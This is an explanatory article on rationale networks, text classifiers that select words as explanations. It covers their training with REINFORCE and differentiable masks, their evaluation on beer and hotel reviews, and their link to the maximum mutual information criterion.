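# Rationale networks and the maximum mutual information criterion

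## What is a rationale network, and what is it meant to show?

A rationale network is a text classifier that selects a small part of its input and then predicts a label from that part alone. The selected words, called the rationale, also serve as an explanation of the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, with fields such as medicine in mind, where people need to check the reasons for a decision before acting on it.

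The first example is a beer review that gives five stars for look and four for smell. The reviewer had expected something different but found the beer delicious, and also describes its colour, finish, modest carbonation and caramel aroma. A model that predicts the five stars for look should produce the rationale "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". "Delicious" is also praise, but it concerns the taste, and the caramel aroma belongs with the smell rating.

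### Two networks and a mask

Write the text as a sequence of words *X* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₗ) and the label as *Y*. In the beer example *Y* is the star rating for look, though most later papers reduce it to good or bad. The first network, the generator, receives the whole text and outputs a mask *M*, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. Around the colour phrase, the ideal mask runs like this:

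| delicious | . | a | very | pleasant | ruby | red-amber | color | with | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each word by its digit gives the rationale, *Z* = *M* ⊙ *X* = (*m*₁*x*₁, …, *m*ₗ*x*ₗ). The model represents each word as a vector, so a zero turns the word into a vector of zeros and a one leaves it unchanged. The review without those six words is the complement, written *X*₋*Z*.

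The second network, the predictor, receives *Z* but not *X* and outputs the label. (Lei and colleagues call this network the encoder, and some later papers call the generator the selector or extractor.) The two networks learn together from texts and labels, without any examples of good rationales.

Lei and colleagues say a rationale should consist of a few short, coherent pieces of text that are enough, on their own, to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. They don't require that a reader find the words convincing, and they assume that a short selection is interpretable.

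Many other explanation methods start from a model that has already been trained. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simpler model to the original model's predictions on the altered versions. Gradient methods calculate how small changes to the input would change the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that produce rationales, groups both as post-hoc methods, which score the words after the model has used the entire text to make its prediction.

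Attention weights look more like a rationale, since the model computes them while making its prediction. An attention layer gives each word a weight, the weights add up to one, and the classifier uses the weighted average of the words' vectors. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes attention as a soft distribution over the words and a rationale as a hard selection of some of them. The usual formula for the weights divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so no weight is exactly zero and every word contributes to the average. A small weight is also weak evidence that a word did not matter, because the vectors being averaged already mix each word with its context. DeYoung and colleagues think this is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

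Bao and colleagues also trained a classifier on a large number of hotel reviews and measured how much its attention differed from the words that people had marked. The average cosine distance was between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the aspect of the hotel. A distance of 0 would mean identical proportions, and 1 would mean no overlap.

A mask permits a stronger claim than a set of weights does, because a predictor that receives only *Z* cannot use the words that were zeroed out. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion". If only the colour phrase is selected, a reader can conclude that the predictor did not use "delicious" or the caramel. The generator did process those words before making its selection, and whether the selection itself can carry information about them is a separate question.

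### Explaining a model and explaining the data

Researchers use rationale networks for two purposes and do not always distinguish between them. One is to explain a given model's output, for example by identifying which words led it to predict five stars. The other is to find the text that accounts for the label in the dataset, regardless of how any particular model uses that text. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of explanation "model-centric" and the second "data-centric", and place rationale networks in the second group. On that view, the selected text and its label can also serve as a cleaned dataset for training another model.

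The founding paper already contains both purposes. Lei and colleagues present the rationale as the basis of the model's decision, and they define sufficiency by comparison with the model's prediction from the full text. But they train against the reviewer's actual rating.

*You Only Forward Once* (2023), which proposes a single network in place of the usual two, includes an example that shows how a rationale can serve one purpose and fail at another. The example is a beer review with a positive label for palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth. The passage that people marked includes the complaint "too sharp for my taste", followed by a milder remark about the bitterness. RNP, the original model of Lei and colleagues, instead selected praise for the beer's complex taste and predicted the right label. That selection may accurately describe what RNP's predictor used, but it is wrong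 as an explanation of the palate rating, because taste is a different aspect with its own rating. The paper's own model selected part of the marked passage, missed the milder second half, and predicted "negative".

This distinction corresponds to two standards for explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For rationales, plausibility usually means agreement with the words that people mark as the reason for a label.

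An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. Yet users would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. In a more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

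It follows, they argue, that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations. Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model's own behaviour. A rationale is *sufficient* if it predicts the label as well as the full text does, and *comprehensive* if the complement predicts the label much worse than the rationale does. To put a number on comprehensiveness, DeYoung and colleagues delete the rationale *r* from the text *x* and record how far the model's confidence in its predicted class *j* falls:

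comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* \ *r*)ⱼ

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.3 when the rationale is removed, the score is 0.6. A score near zero suggests that the model did not need the rationale to reach its answer.

Not all researchers agree that rationale networks need such tests. DeYoung and colleagues write that hard selection provides faithful explanations "by construction". Jacovi and Goldberg reject that kind of argument in general, and say that a model claimed to be inherently interpretable should face the same tests as a post-hoc method. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and would rather measure degrees of it.

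### The beer and hotel reviews

Most experiments on rationale networks use two collections of reviews. The more important is BeerAdvocate, named after the website it comes from. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) assembled it for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. It holds 1,586,259 reviews, each with separate ratings for the beer's feel, look, smell, taste and overall quality. Work on rationales normally uses the ratings for look, smell and feel, which it calls appearance, aroma and palate.

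McAuley and colleagues also needed to know which aspect each sentence discusses. They first paid crowd workers to label the 9,245 sentences of 1,000 reviews, but the workers agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). McAuley and colleagues then recruited two people who could answer some questions about beer. These two labeled the same reviews independently and reached a kappa of 0.93. Rationale researchers now use 994 of the annotated reviews as a test set.

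These labels record what a sentence is about, which may differ from why the beer got its rating. For example, a sentence saying that the beer is brown counts as appearance text, whether or not the colour affected the rating.

The ratings for different aspects within a review are also correlated, at 63.5% on average. Lei and colleagues worried that this would confuse a model, so they built a less correlated subset for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict each rating from the other four and kept the reviews where its predictions were worst. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. Researchers still use both versions, the original mainly to study misleading cues.

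The second collection, HotelReview, comes from TripAdvisor and covers location, service and cleanliness. To collect human rationales, Bao and colleagues sampled 100 positive and 100 negative reviews for each aspect and gave them to five students. The students highlighted words that were short and coherent yet sufficient to support the label, and could reverse a label they thought was wrong. The beer annotations instead mark all the text on an aspect.

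To turn ratings into two classes, researchers drop the middling ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, beers at 0.6 or above count as positive and those at 0.4 or below as negative. Hotels count as positive above three stars and negative below three. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the annotated test reviews that result:

| Collection | Aspect | Positive | Negative | Average length in words | Share of words marked |
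|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | Appearance | 923 | 13 | 126 | 18.5% |
| BeerAdvocate | Aroma | 848 | 29 | 127 | 15.6% |
| BeerAdvocate | Palate | 785 | 20 | 128 | 12.4% |
| HotelReview | Location | 104 | 96 | 155 | 8.5% |
| HotelReview | Service | 101 | 99 | 152 | 11.5% |
| HotelReview | Cleanliness | 99 | 101 | 147 | 8.9% |

The beer test sets are extremely lopsided. A model that answered "positive" to every appearance review would be right 98.6% of the time, so accuracy on these reviews shows very little.

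### Scoring a selection

Researchers mainly compare models by how much their selections overlap with the human annotations, as *FR* (2022) does, following earlier work. Suppose people marked 20 words in a 120-word review, the model selected 16, and 12 words are in both groups. Precision (*P*) is the share of the selected words that people also marked, 12/16 or 75%. Recall (*R*) is the share of the marked words that the model also selected, 12/20 or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 67% here. Papers also report sparsity (*S*), the share of the text that the model selected, which is 16/120 or about 13%.

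A model's sparsity, the share of words it selects, limits its recall and F1. People marked 18.5% of the words in the appearance reviews, so a model that selects 10% can find at most about 54% of them, and its F1 cannot go much above 70% even if every selected word is correct. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) report a model that comes close to this limit at 10% sparsity, with a precision of 93.6%, a recall of 50.7% and an F1 of 65.7%. Its F1 falls short of 100% mostly because it selects so few words, not because it selects the wrong ones, so F1 scores are only comparable between models that select similar amounts of text.

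Lei and colleagues used a more lenient measure for the first results. They reported only precision, and counted a word as correct if it fell anywhere inside a sentence on the right aspect. Their better generator reached 96.3% precision on appearance while selecting 14% of the text, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that selected 13%.

F1 measures plausibility, but some researchers also treat the overlap as a sign that a model has found the cause of the label. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues does so on the grounds that annotators assign the label by looking at the relevant words. This is only loosely true of BeerAdvocate, where reviewers gave the stars after drinking the beer and other people labelled the sentences later.

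The hotel annotations also leave out some reasonable evidence. *You Only Forward Once* reports a model that classified every cleanliness review in the test set correctly, although its selections had an F1 of only 52.1% against the annotations. The researchers read some of the selections to find out why. In one location review, the annotators had marked only "good location", while the model had also selected a phrase about being close to Potsdam, which is reasonable evidence but counts as an error. In a cleanliness review, the annotators had marked the general verdicts but not the specific complaints that supported them. The researchers had an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but their examples are persuasive. Even careful annotators differ. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators of film reviews with the majority, the average F1 was about 80%.

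## How does a model learn to select words that nobody has marked?

RNP trains only on texts and their labels, so it learns which words to select by trial and error. Its generator randomly samples a selection of words, and its predictor estimates the label from them. Training then makes similar selections more likely if the error was low and less likely if it was high.

### From a review to a cost

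RNP's generator contains two recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary along. One reads the review forwards and the other backwards, so at each word the generator has a summary of the text on either side. A final layer turns the two summaries into a score *a*ₜ for the word in position *t*, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of selection:

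*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ₜ))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

Lei and colleagues built two versions of the generator. The independent version draws each digit of the mask separately, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its digits. Each *p*ₜ depends on the whole review, so "pleasant" can get a high probability next to "color" and a low one next to "aroma". But the generator cannot coordinate the draws. If two phrases in a review praise the colour and either phrase would be enough, a generator that gives every word in both a probability of 0.5 will usually select fragments of each.

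In the recurrent version, each probability *p*(*m*ₜ | *X*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁) depends on the digits already drawn. An extra recurrent layer records earlier picks, so the generator can finish a phrase it has started or skip a second phrase that repeats the first, but it has to draw the digits in order.

The predictor then reads the masked text and outputs a rating *ŷ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost of the mask is the squared error of that rating plus a penalty Ω for long or broken-up selections:

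cost(*M*) = (*ŷ*(*M* ⊙ *X*) − *Y*)² + Ω(*M*)

Without the penalty, the generator could select the entire review and leave an ordinary text classifier. Since the mask is random, training minimises the average cost over all the masks that the generator might draw, each weighted by its probability:

E[cost] = Σ *p*(*M* | *X*) · cost(*M*), summed over all masks *M*

The generator's parameters, φ, affect this average through the probabilities, and the predictor's parameters, θ, affect it through the errors.

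### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation does this calculation efficiently. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the network, multiplying the slope of each step by the slope of the next.

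A mask breaks this chain. If the generator selected every word with a probability above 0.5, raising a word's probability from 0.70 to 0.71 would leave its digit at 1 and the predictor's input unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out that the slope of such a unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold. Backpropagation therefore multiplies by zero at the mask, and no signal reaches the generator. The predictor can still learn by backpropagation, because for any given mask its error varies smoothly with its parameters.

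Random selection removes part of the difficulty, because raising a word's selection probability from 0.70 to 0.71 makes masks that contain the word slightly more common, which changes the average loss. But a 126-word review has 2¹²⁶ possible masks, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷, too many for any computer to add up their losses.

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks instead. Their derivation starts from the fact that the cost of a fixed mask does not depend on φ, so only the probability needs differentiating:

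∂E[cost]/∂φ = Σ cost(*M*) · ∂*p*(*M* | *X*)/∂φ

The derivative of log *p* is the derivative of *p* divided by *p*. Rearranged, this gives ∂*p*/∂φ = *p* · ∂log *p*/∂φ, and substituting it into the sum gives

∂E[cost]/∂φ = Σ *p*(*M* | *X*) · cost(*M*) · ∂log *p*(*M* | *X*)/∂φ = E[cost(*M*) · ∂log *p*(*M* | *X*)/∂φ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the generator, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. The estimate needs only the value of the cost for each mask, so no gradient has to pass back through the mask. This method, called REINFORCE or the score-function estimator, comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent also learns from a reward it cannot differentiate. The predictor's gradient is simpler to estimate, because ordinary backpropagation gives ∂cost/∂θ for each of the same masks and the estimate is their average.

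For the independent generator, the derivative of log *p*(*M* | *X*) with respect to a word's score is *m*ₜ − *p*ₜ, so the estimated gradient for each word is (*m*ₜ − *p*ₜ) × cost. Bengio and colleagues prove this formula for yes-or-no units in general.

### One training step by hand

Take the four-word review "lovely colour, dull taste", with five stars for look, so that *Y* = 1. A new generator gives every word a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Suppose the predictor's current rule is to start at 0.5, add 0.3 if it receives "lovely", subtract 0.1 if it receives "dull", and ignore the other two words. The penalty is 0.05 for each selected word, with contiguity left out for simplicity. The generator draws two masks:

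| | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Selected words | lovely colour | colour dull |
| Predicted rating | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Length penalty | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Multiplying each cost by *m*ₜ − 0.5 gives the gradient for each word's score. There are only 16 possible masks, so the true gradient is also easy to calculate, and the last row gives it for comparison.

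| Gradient | lovely | colour | dull | taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From mask A | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| From mask B | −0.23 | +0.23 | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average of A and B | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
| Average with a baseline of 0.30 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| True gradient | −0.048 | +0.013 | +0.033 | +0.013 |

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the score. With a learning rate of 1, which is much larger than normal, the probability of "lovely" correctly rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and that of "dull" correctly falls to 0.48. But "colour" drops to 0.46 and "taste" rises to 0.54, although this predictor ignores both words and the true gradient would lower both slightly to shorten the rationale. This happens because every cost is positive, so each mask lowers the probabilities of the words it includes and raises those of the words it leaves out. Both masks happened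 to include "colour" and leave out "taste".

Such accidents cancel over many draws, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that the average of its estimates is the true gradient. But the estimates have high variance, so any one of them can be far off.

Subtracting a typical cost, or baseline, from every cost before multiplying removes much of the scatter in the estimates. Bengio and colleagues prove that subtracting any constant leaves the average of the estimates unchanged. If recent costs have averaged 0.30, mask A's cost is 0.16 below the baseline and mask B's is 0.16 above it. The two contributions to "colour" cancel, as do those to "taste", leaving a net change only for the words on which the masks differ.

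The predictor learns from the same two masks. Its ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 were both too low, so backpropagation raises its ratings for both "lovely colour" and "colour dull". The predictor trains on whatever words the generator selects, so poor selections can teach it to predict a good rating from the wrong words.

The noise is much worse in a real review than in the four-word example, because a single cost is used to judge more than a hundred separate choices. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), the variance of REINFORCE grows in proportion to the number of random choices. Bengio and colleagues used yes-or-no units to switch parts of an image classifier on and off, and had to give the switching network a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest. Lei and colleagues list variance reduction as a possible improvement to their method.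 *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which also trains its generator with REINFORCE, scores selections by the predictor's accuracy instead of its loss, because accuracy is bounded and a very bad guess therefore cannot produce an enormous update.

### Masks that let a gradient through

The main alternatives replace the all-or-nothing draw for each word with a differentiable function. Each word then gets its own training signal: how the loss would change if slightly more of that word reached the predictor. This makes the gradient estimates much less noisy, but most of these methods introduce some bias.

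Jang and colleagues' method is the Gumbel-softmax. For each word the generator outputs two scores, *a*₁ for selecting it and *a*₀ for leaving it out. The program adds a random number to each, *G* = −log(−log *U*), where *U* is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing whichever total is larger selects the word with exactly the intended probability, and the randomness now comes from outside the network. The choice itself is still all or nothing, so the method replaces it with a soft version:

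*s* = exp((*a*₁ + *G*₁)/τ) / [exp((*a*₁ + *G*₁)/τ) + exp((*a*₀ + *G*₀)/τ)]

The number τ is the temperature. If a word's totals are 1.0 for selecting it and 0.5 for leaving it out, its mask value is 0.52 at a temperature of 5, 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures bring the mask close to zeros and ones but make the gradients erratic, and high temperatures do the opposite. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually during training.

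A soft mask is a problem for rationales because multiplying a word's vector by 0.62, or even by 0.01, does not remove the word. The predictor therefore trains on texts in which every word is still partly present. The gradient is also a biased estimate for the loss under the hard mask, which is the loss that matters, although it is unbiased for the loss under the soft mask (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020, *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*).

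In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) accepted that mismatch. They trained a selector to find the *k* words that best account for an existing model's output, and chose the soft method because it had lower variance than REINFORCE. Their program draws *k* soft samples, each spread over the whole text, and gives every word the largest of its *k* values. After training, the selector keeps the *k* words with the highest scores.

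The straight-through estimator avoids the soft input. It applies a hard mask to calculate the prediction, then calculates the gradient as if the mask had been soft. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) combines this estimator with Gumbel noise in a rationale network built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. The predictor receives zeros for the masked words from the beginning, so it never trains on words outside the rationale. But the prediction and the gradient come from different functions, and Paulus and colleagues note that straight-through methods are not known to give unbiased estimates of any gradient.

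In the four-word review with "dull" left out, adding "lovely" lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.04, a change of −0.21. The simplest straight-through estimator, without Gumbel noise, uses the slope of the error at the sampled mask instead of this change. The slope is −0.12 if the mask contains "lovely" and −0.30 if it does not. If the generator selects the word half the time, the slopes average to −0.21, which equals the actual change. If it selects the word nine times in ten, the average is −0.138, which has the right sign but is about a third too small.

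A refinement called ReinMax reduces this bias by averaging the slopes at the two ends of the jump, which gives exactly −0.21 in the example. However, its gradient is noisier. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) compared the two methods on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a discrete code and reconstructs them. The standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. Paulus and colleagues reduce the variance without changing the bias. They keep the sampled hard mask and average the backward calculation over several sets of noise that would all have produced it, so the predictor still runs only once.

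Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, took a different route and designed a random variable that often equals exactly 0 or 1 but still has a usable slope. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. Depending on these, most of the probability can lie near 0, near 1, in the middle or at both ends. The generator outputs an α and a β for each word, and the mask value follows in three steps:

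1. Draw *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and calculate *k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/β))^(1/α), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. Stretch the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with *t* = −0.1 + 1.2*k*.
3. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

With α and β both at 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0, about 21% give exactly 1, and the rest give values in between. Clipped values have zero slope, so the prediction error reaches the generator only through the in-between draws, but the resulting gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the model's own expected loss. The probability of an exact zero also has a simple formula, so the expected length of the rationale is easy to calculate and control.

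The drawback of this design is that the mask is no longer strictly yes or no. Even after training, a word gets a partial weight if its most likely value is between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 still excludes a word completely, but the selected words can have different weights, much as they do under attention.

In tests of the estimators, low variance generally matters more than lack of bias. Jang and colleagues trained networks with yes-or-no units to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with the Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with its straight-through version. On a second task, the straight-through version barely beat REINFORCE, at 111.5 against 112.2, while the Gumbel-softmax reached 105.0. But *REBAR* (2017), which combines REINFORCE with a soft sample to reduce its variance, includes a toy problem on which only the unbiased estimators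 converge to the correct answer, because a biased method can converge to the wrong one.

Bastings and colleagues made the most direct comparison for rationales by rebuilding RNP with REINFORCE and testing it against their own model. On the beer reviews, both models selected 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. Their model had higher precision than the REINFORCE model, with 98.1% versus 94.8% for appearance, 96.8% versus 95.1% for smell and 89.8% versus 80.5% for palate. They also tested both models on classifying sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Using about 40% of the text, their model was right 45.8% of the time and the REINFORCE model 42.2%, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that read all of it.

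The estimator may not be the only reason the Kumaraswamy model did better. That model's length penalty adjusted automatically to reach a target. Bastings and colleagues tried the same thing with the REINFORCE model, but it became unstable and sometimes selected every word. Partial weights may also have given the predictor extra information.

### The results of 2016

Lei and colleagues had only REINFORCE, without these refinements, and it worked well enough to establish the design. They first tested a predictor on the full text of the beer reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.0087, or typically about half a star. A support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that used single words and word pairs, had a higher error, 0.0100, even with six times as much data. When they added the generator, the error stayed close to the full-text figure even though the predictor received only a small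 part of each review.

To test the rationales themselves, they trained a separate model for each aspect on its less correlated reviews. The table gives sentence-level precision in per cent. Every method selected 13% or 14% of the text for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
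| RNP, independent selection | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| RNP, recurrent selection | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

RNP leads attention by about 15 points each on appearance and palate, and by less on smell. The comparison somewhat favors RNP, because Lei and colleagues took the attention model's highest-weighted words even though its training had not rewarded short selections. Still, the result shows that a generator can learn to select the right sentences from ratings alone. Recurrent selection added only 0.9 to 1.5 points, so coordinating the draws mattered much less than using a hard selection.

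The learning curves for smell are consistent with trial and error. Both versions of the generator selected words poorly for the first few passes through the data, then reached high precision. The recurrent generator generally learned faster, but the two ended with similar precision.

The kind of label also affects how well the model selects words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that a rebuilt RNP reached 90.1% precision on appearance when it trained on the ratings and selected 10% of the words. With the ratings reduced to good or bad, precision was 86.1%. The paper attributes the difference to the finer supervision that exact ratings provide. In a two-class task, many different selections lead to the same correct answer, so the error is less useful for separating good selections from poor ones.

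The second experiment used no ratings. It used 16,000 pairs of questions that users of AskUbuntu, a forum for the Ubuntu operating system, had marked as similar. The predictor turned the selected words into a vector and was trained to place a question closer to a similar one than to random others. For each test question, the model ranked 20 candidates by similarity. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is high when the similar questions come near the top. They had no annotated rationales for these questions, so they judged a selection by how well it could replace the full text.

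| Text used | Share of words | Score on development set | Score on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body only | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| RNP, independent | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| RNP, independent | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| RNP, recurrent | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| RNP, recurrent | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues write that the rationales reach 56.5, close to the score for titles. That figure comes from the development set, which they also used to choose among models. On the test set, the best rationales scored 55.6 against 60.0 for titles, and needed a third of the text. At around a tenth of the text, the rationales scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than the full body. These results are much weaker than those for beer, although it is useful to be able to discard nine-tenths of a question without making retrieval worse. Comparing rationales with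 titles also misses some sensible selections, such as error messages, which people rarely put in a title but which help to identify two questions about the same fault.

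## Why does accurate prediction maximise mutual information?

The generator in a rationale network learns which words to select only from how well the predictor does with them. Later papers describe this training as a search for the words that share the most information with the label, a rule called the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) seeks to replace the criterion but describes it as almost the default choice for finding rationales. The criterion defines the best selection without reference to any particular predictor, so it can be used to judge what training achieves.

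### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome with probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*) bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, and something that happens one time in ten carries 3.3 bits. The entropy of a label is its average surprise:

*H*(*Y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) · log₂(1/*p*(*y*)), summed over the possible labels *y*

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained on 16,891 positive and 16,891 negative reviews of beer appearance, so the label has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The annotated test reviews are lopsided, and their label has an entropy of only 0.106 bits, so a rationale can provide at most that much information about it.

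Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the rationale:

*H*(*Y* | *Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) · *H*(*Y* | *Z* = *z*), summed over the possible rationales *z*

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

The mutual information is zero if the rationale and the label are independent, and it equals *H*(*Y*) if the rationale determines the label. It is also the average of the logarithm of *p*(*y*, *z*) / (*p*(*y*)*p*(*z*)), a ratio that compares how often a label and a rationale occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

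Suppose, for example, that half the reviews are positive and that *Z* records only whether a review contains the word "lovely". Reviews with the word are positive 80% of the time, and reviews without it are negative 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.722 bits, so the word carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The figure is this low because a coin toss would already be right half the time. A word that agreed with the label 90% of the time would carry 0.531 bits, nearly twice as much.

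### From information to prediction error

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write the MMI problem as

maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) over masks *M* in *S*, where *Z* = *M* ⊙ *X*

Here *S* is the set of allowed masks, those that are short and contiguous enough. Mutual information is an average over a population of reviews, so the problem optimises the rule that gives each review its mask, although the formula appears to choose a single mask. In a rationale network, this rule is the generator.

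The dataset fixes *H*(*Y*), whichever words the rule selects. Since *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is *H*(*Y*) minus *H*(*Y* | *Z*), the rule maximises the mutual information by minimising *H*(*Y* | *Z*), the uncertainty about *Y* left after reading the rationale.

A selection can never carry more information about the label than the text it came from, so the full text always reaches the maximum. How far a shorter rationale falls below the maximum depends on how much it changes the probabilities of the labels:

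*I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z*) = E[KL(*P*(*Y* | *X*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *Z*))]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from expecting the second distribution when the first is true. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two are identical. A rationale therefore reaches the maximum exactly when it is sufficient, meaning that it gives the same label probabilities as the full text. Some later models minimise this divergence instead of maximising mutual information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that this also amounts to predicting the label well from the selected features.

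Nobody knows the true probabilities *P*(*Y* | *Z*), however, so nobody can calculate *H*(*Y* | *Z*) directly. The predictor supplies an estimate, *q*(*Y* | *Z*), and training measures its cross-entropy, the average surprise of the actual labels under that estimate:

*H*c = E[log₂(1/*q*(*Y* | *Z*))] = *H*(*Y* | *Z*) + E[KL(*P*(*Y* | *Z*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *Z*))]

The divergence at the end is the cost of the predictor's mistakes. Because it cannot be negative, the cross-entropy is never lower than *H*(*Y* | *Z*), and the two are equal only if the predictor gives the right probabilities for every rationale. Subtracting both from *H*(*Y*) gives a lower bound on the information:

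*H*(*Y*) − *H*c ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits this type of bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and notes that it becomes a usable estimate when the first entropy is known. Mutual information is generally hard to measure from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that basic statistical limits apply to guaranteed lower bounds for entropy, but not to upper bounds from cross-entropy. Rationale networks are an easy case because counting the labels gives *H*(*Y*), which is at most 1 bit for two classes.

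In the "lovely" example, the amount of information that a predictor can certify depends on the probability it gives to the class that the word indicates:

| Predictor's probability | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Information certified (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 1.340 | −0.340 |

The word carries 0.278 bits in every row, but only the predictor that outputs 0.8 gives a bound that high. An underconfident predictor's bound misses almost half of the information, and a very overconfident predictor does worse than a coin toss because it assigns a very low probability to the correct label in one review in five. All four predictors have the same accuracy, so a tight bound requires accurate probabilities, not just correct answers.

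Training both networks to reduce the cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The predictor's updates bring the bound closer to the true value for the current selections, and the generator's updates adjust the selections to raise the bound further.

RNP itself used squared error on the star ratings. Minimising squared error also minimises cross-entropy if the ratings are normally distributed around the prediction with a fixed variance σ², because the surprise of a rating, in nats, is then (*Y* − *ŷ*)² / (2σ²) plus a constant. Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot follow a normal distribution exactly, so the criterion is an approximation for the original model. It is also an approximation for a generator that learns from the predictor's accuracy, as the one in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* does.

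### Learning to Explain

Chen and colleagues' method, L2X ("learning to explain"), explains an existing classifier by selecting *k* features of each input. The classifier gives each input *x* a distribution over labels, *P*ₘ(*Y* | *x*). Chen and colleagues define the best selection rule as the one that maximises the mutual information between the selected features, *x*_S, and the classifier's output.

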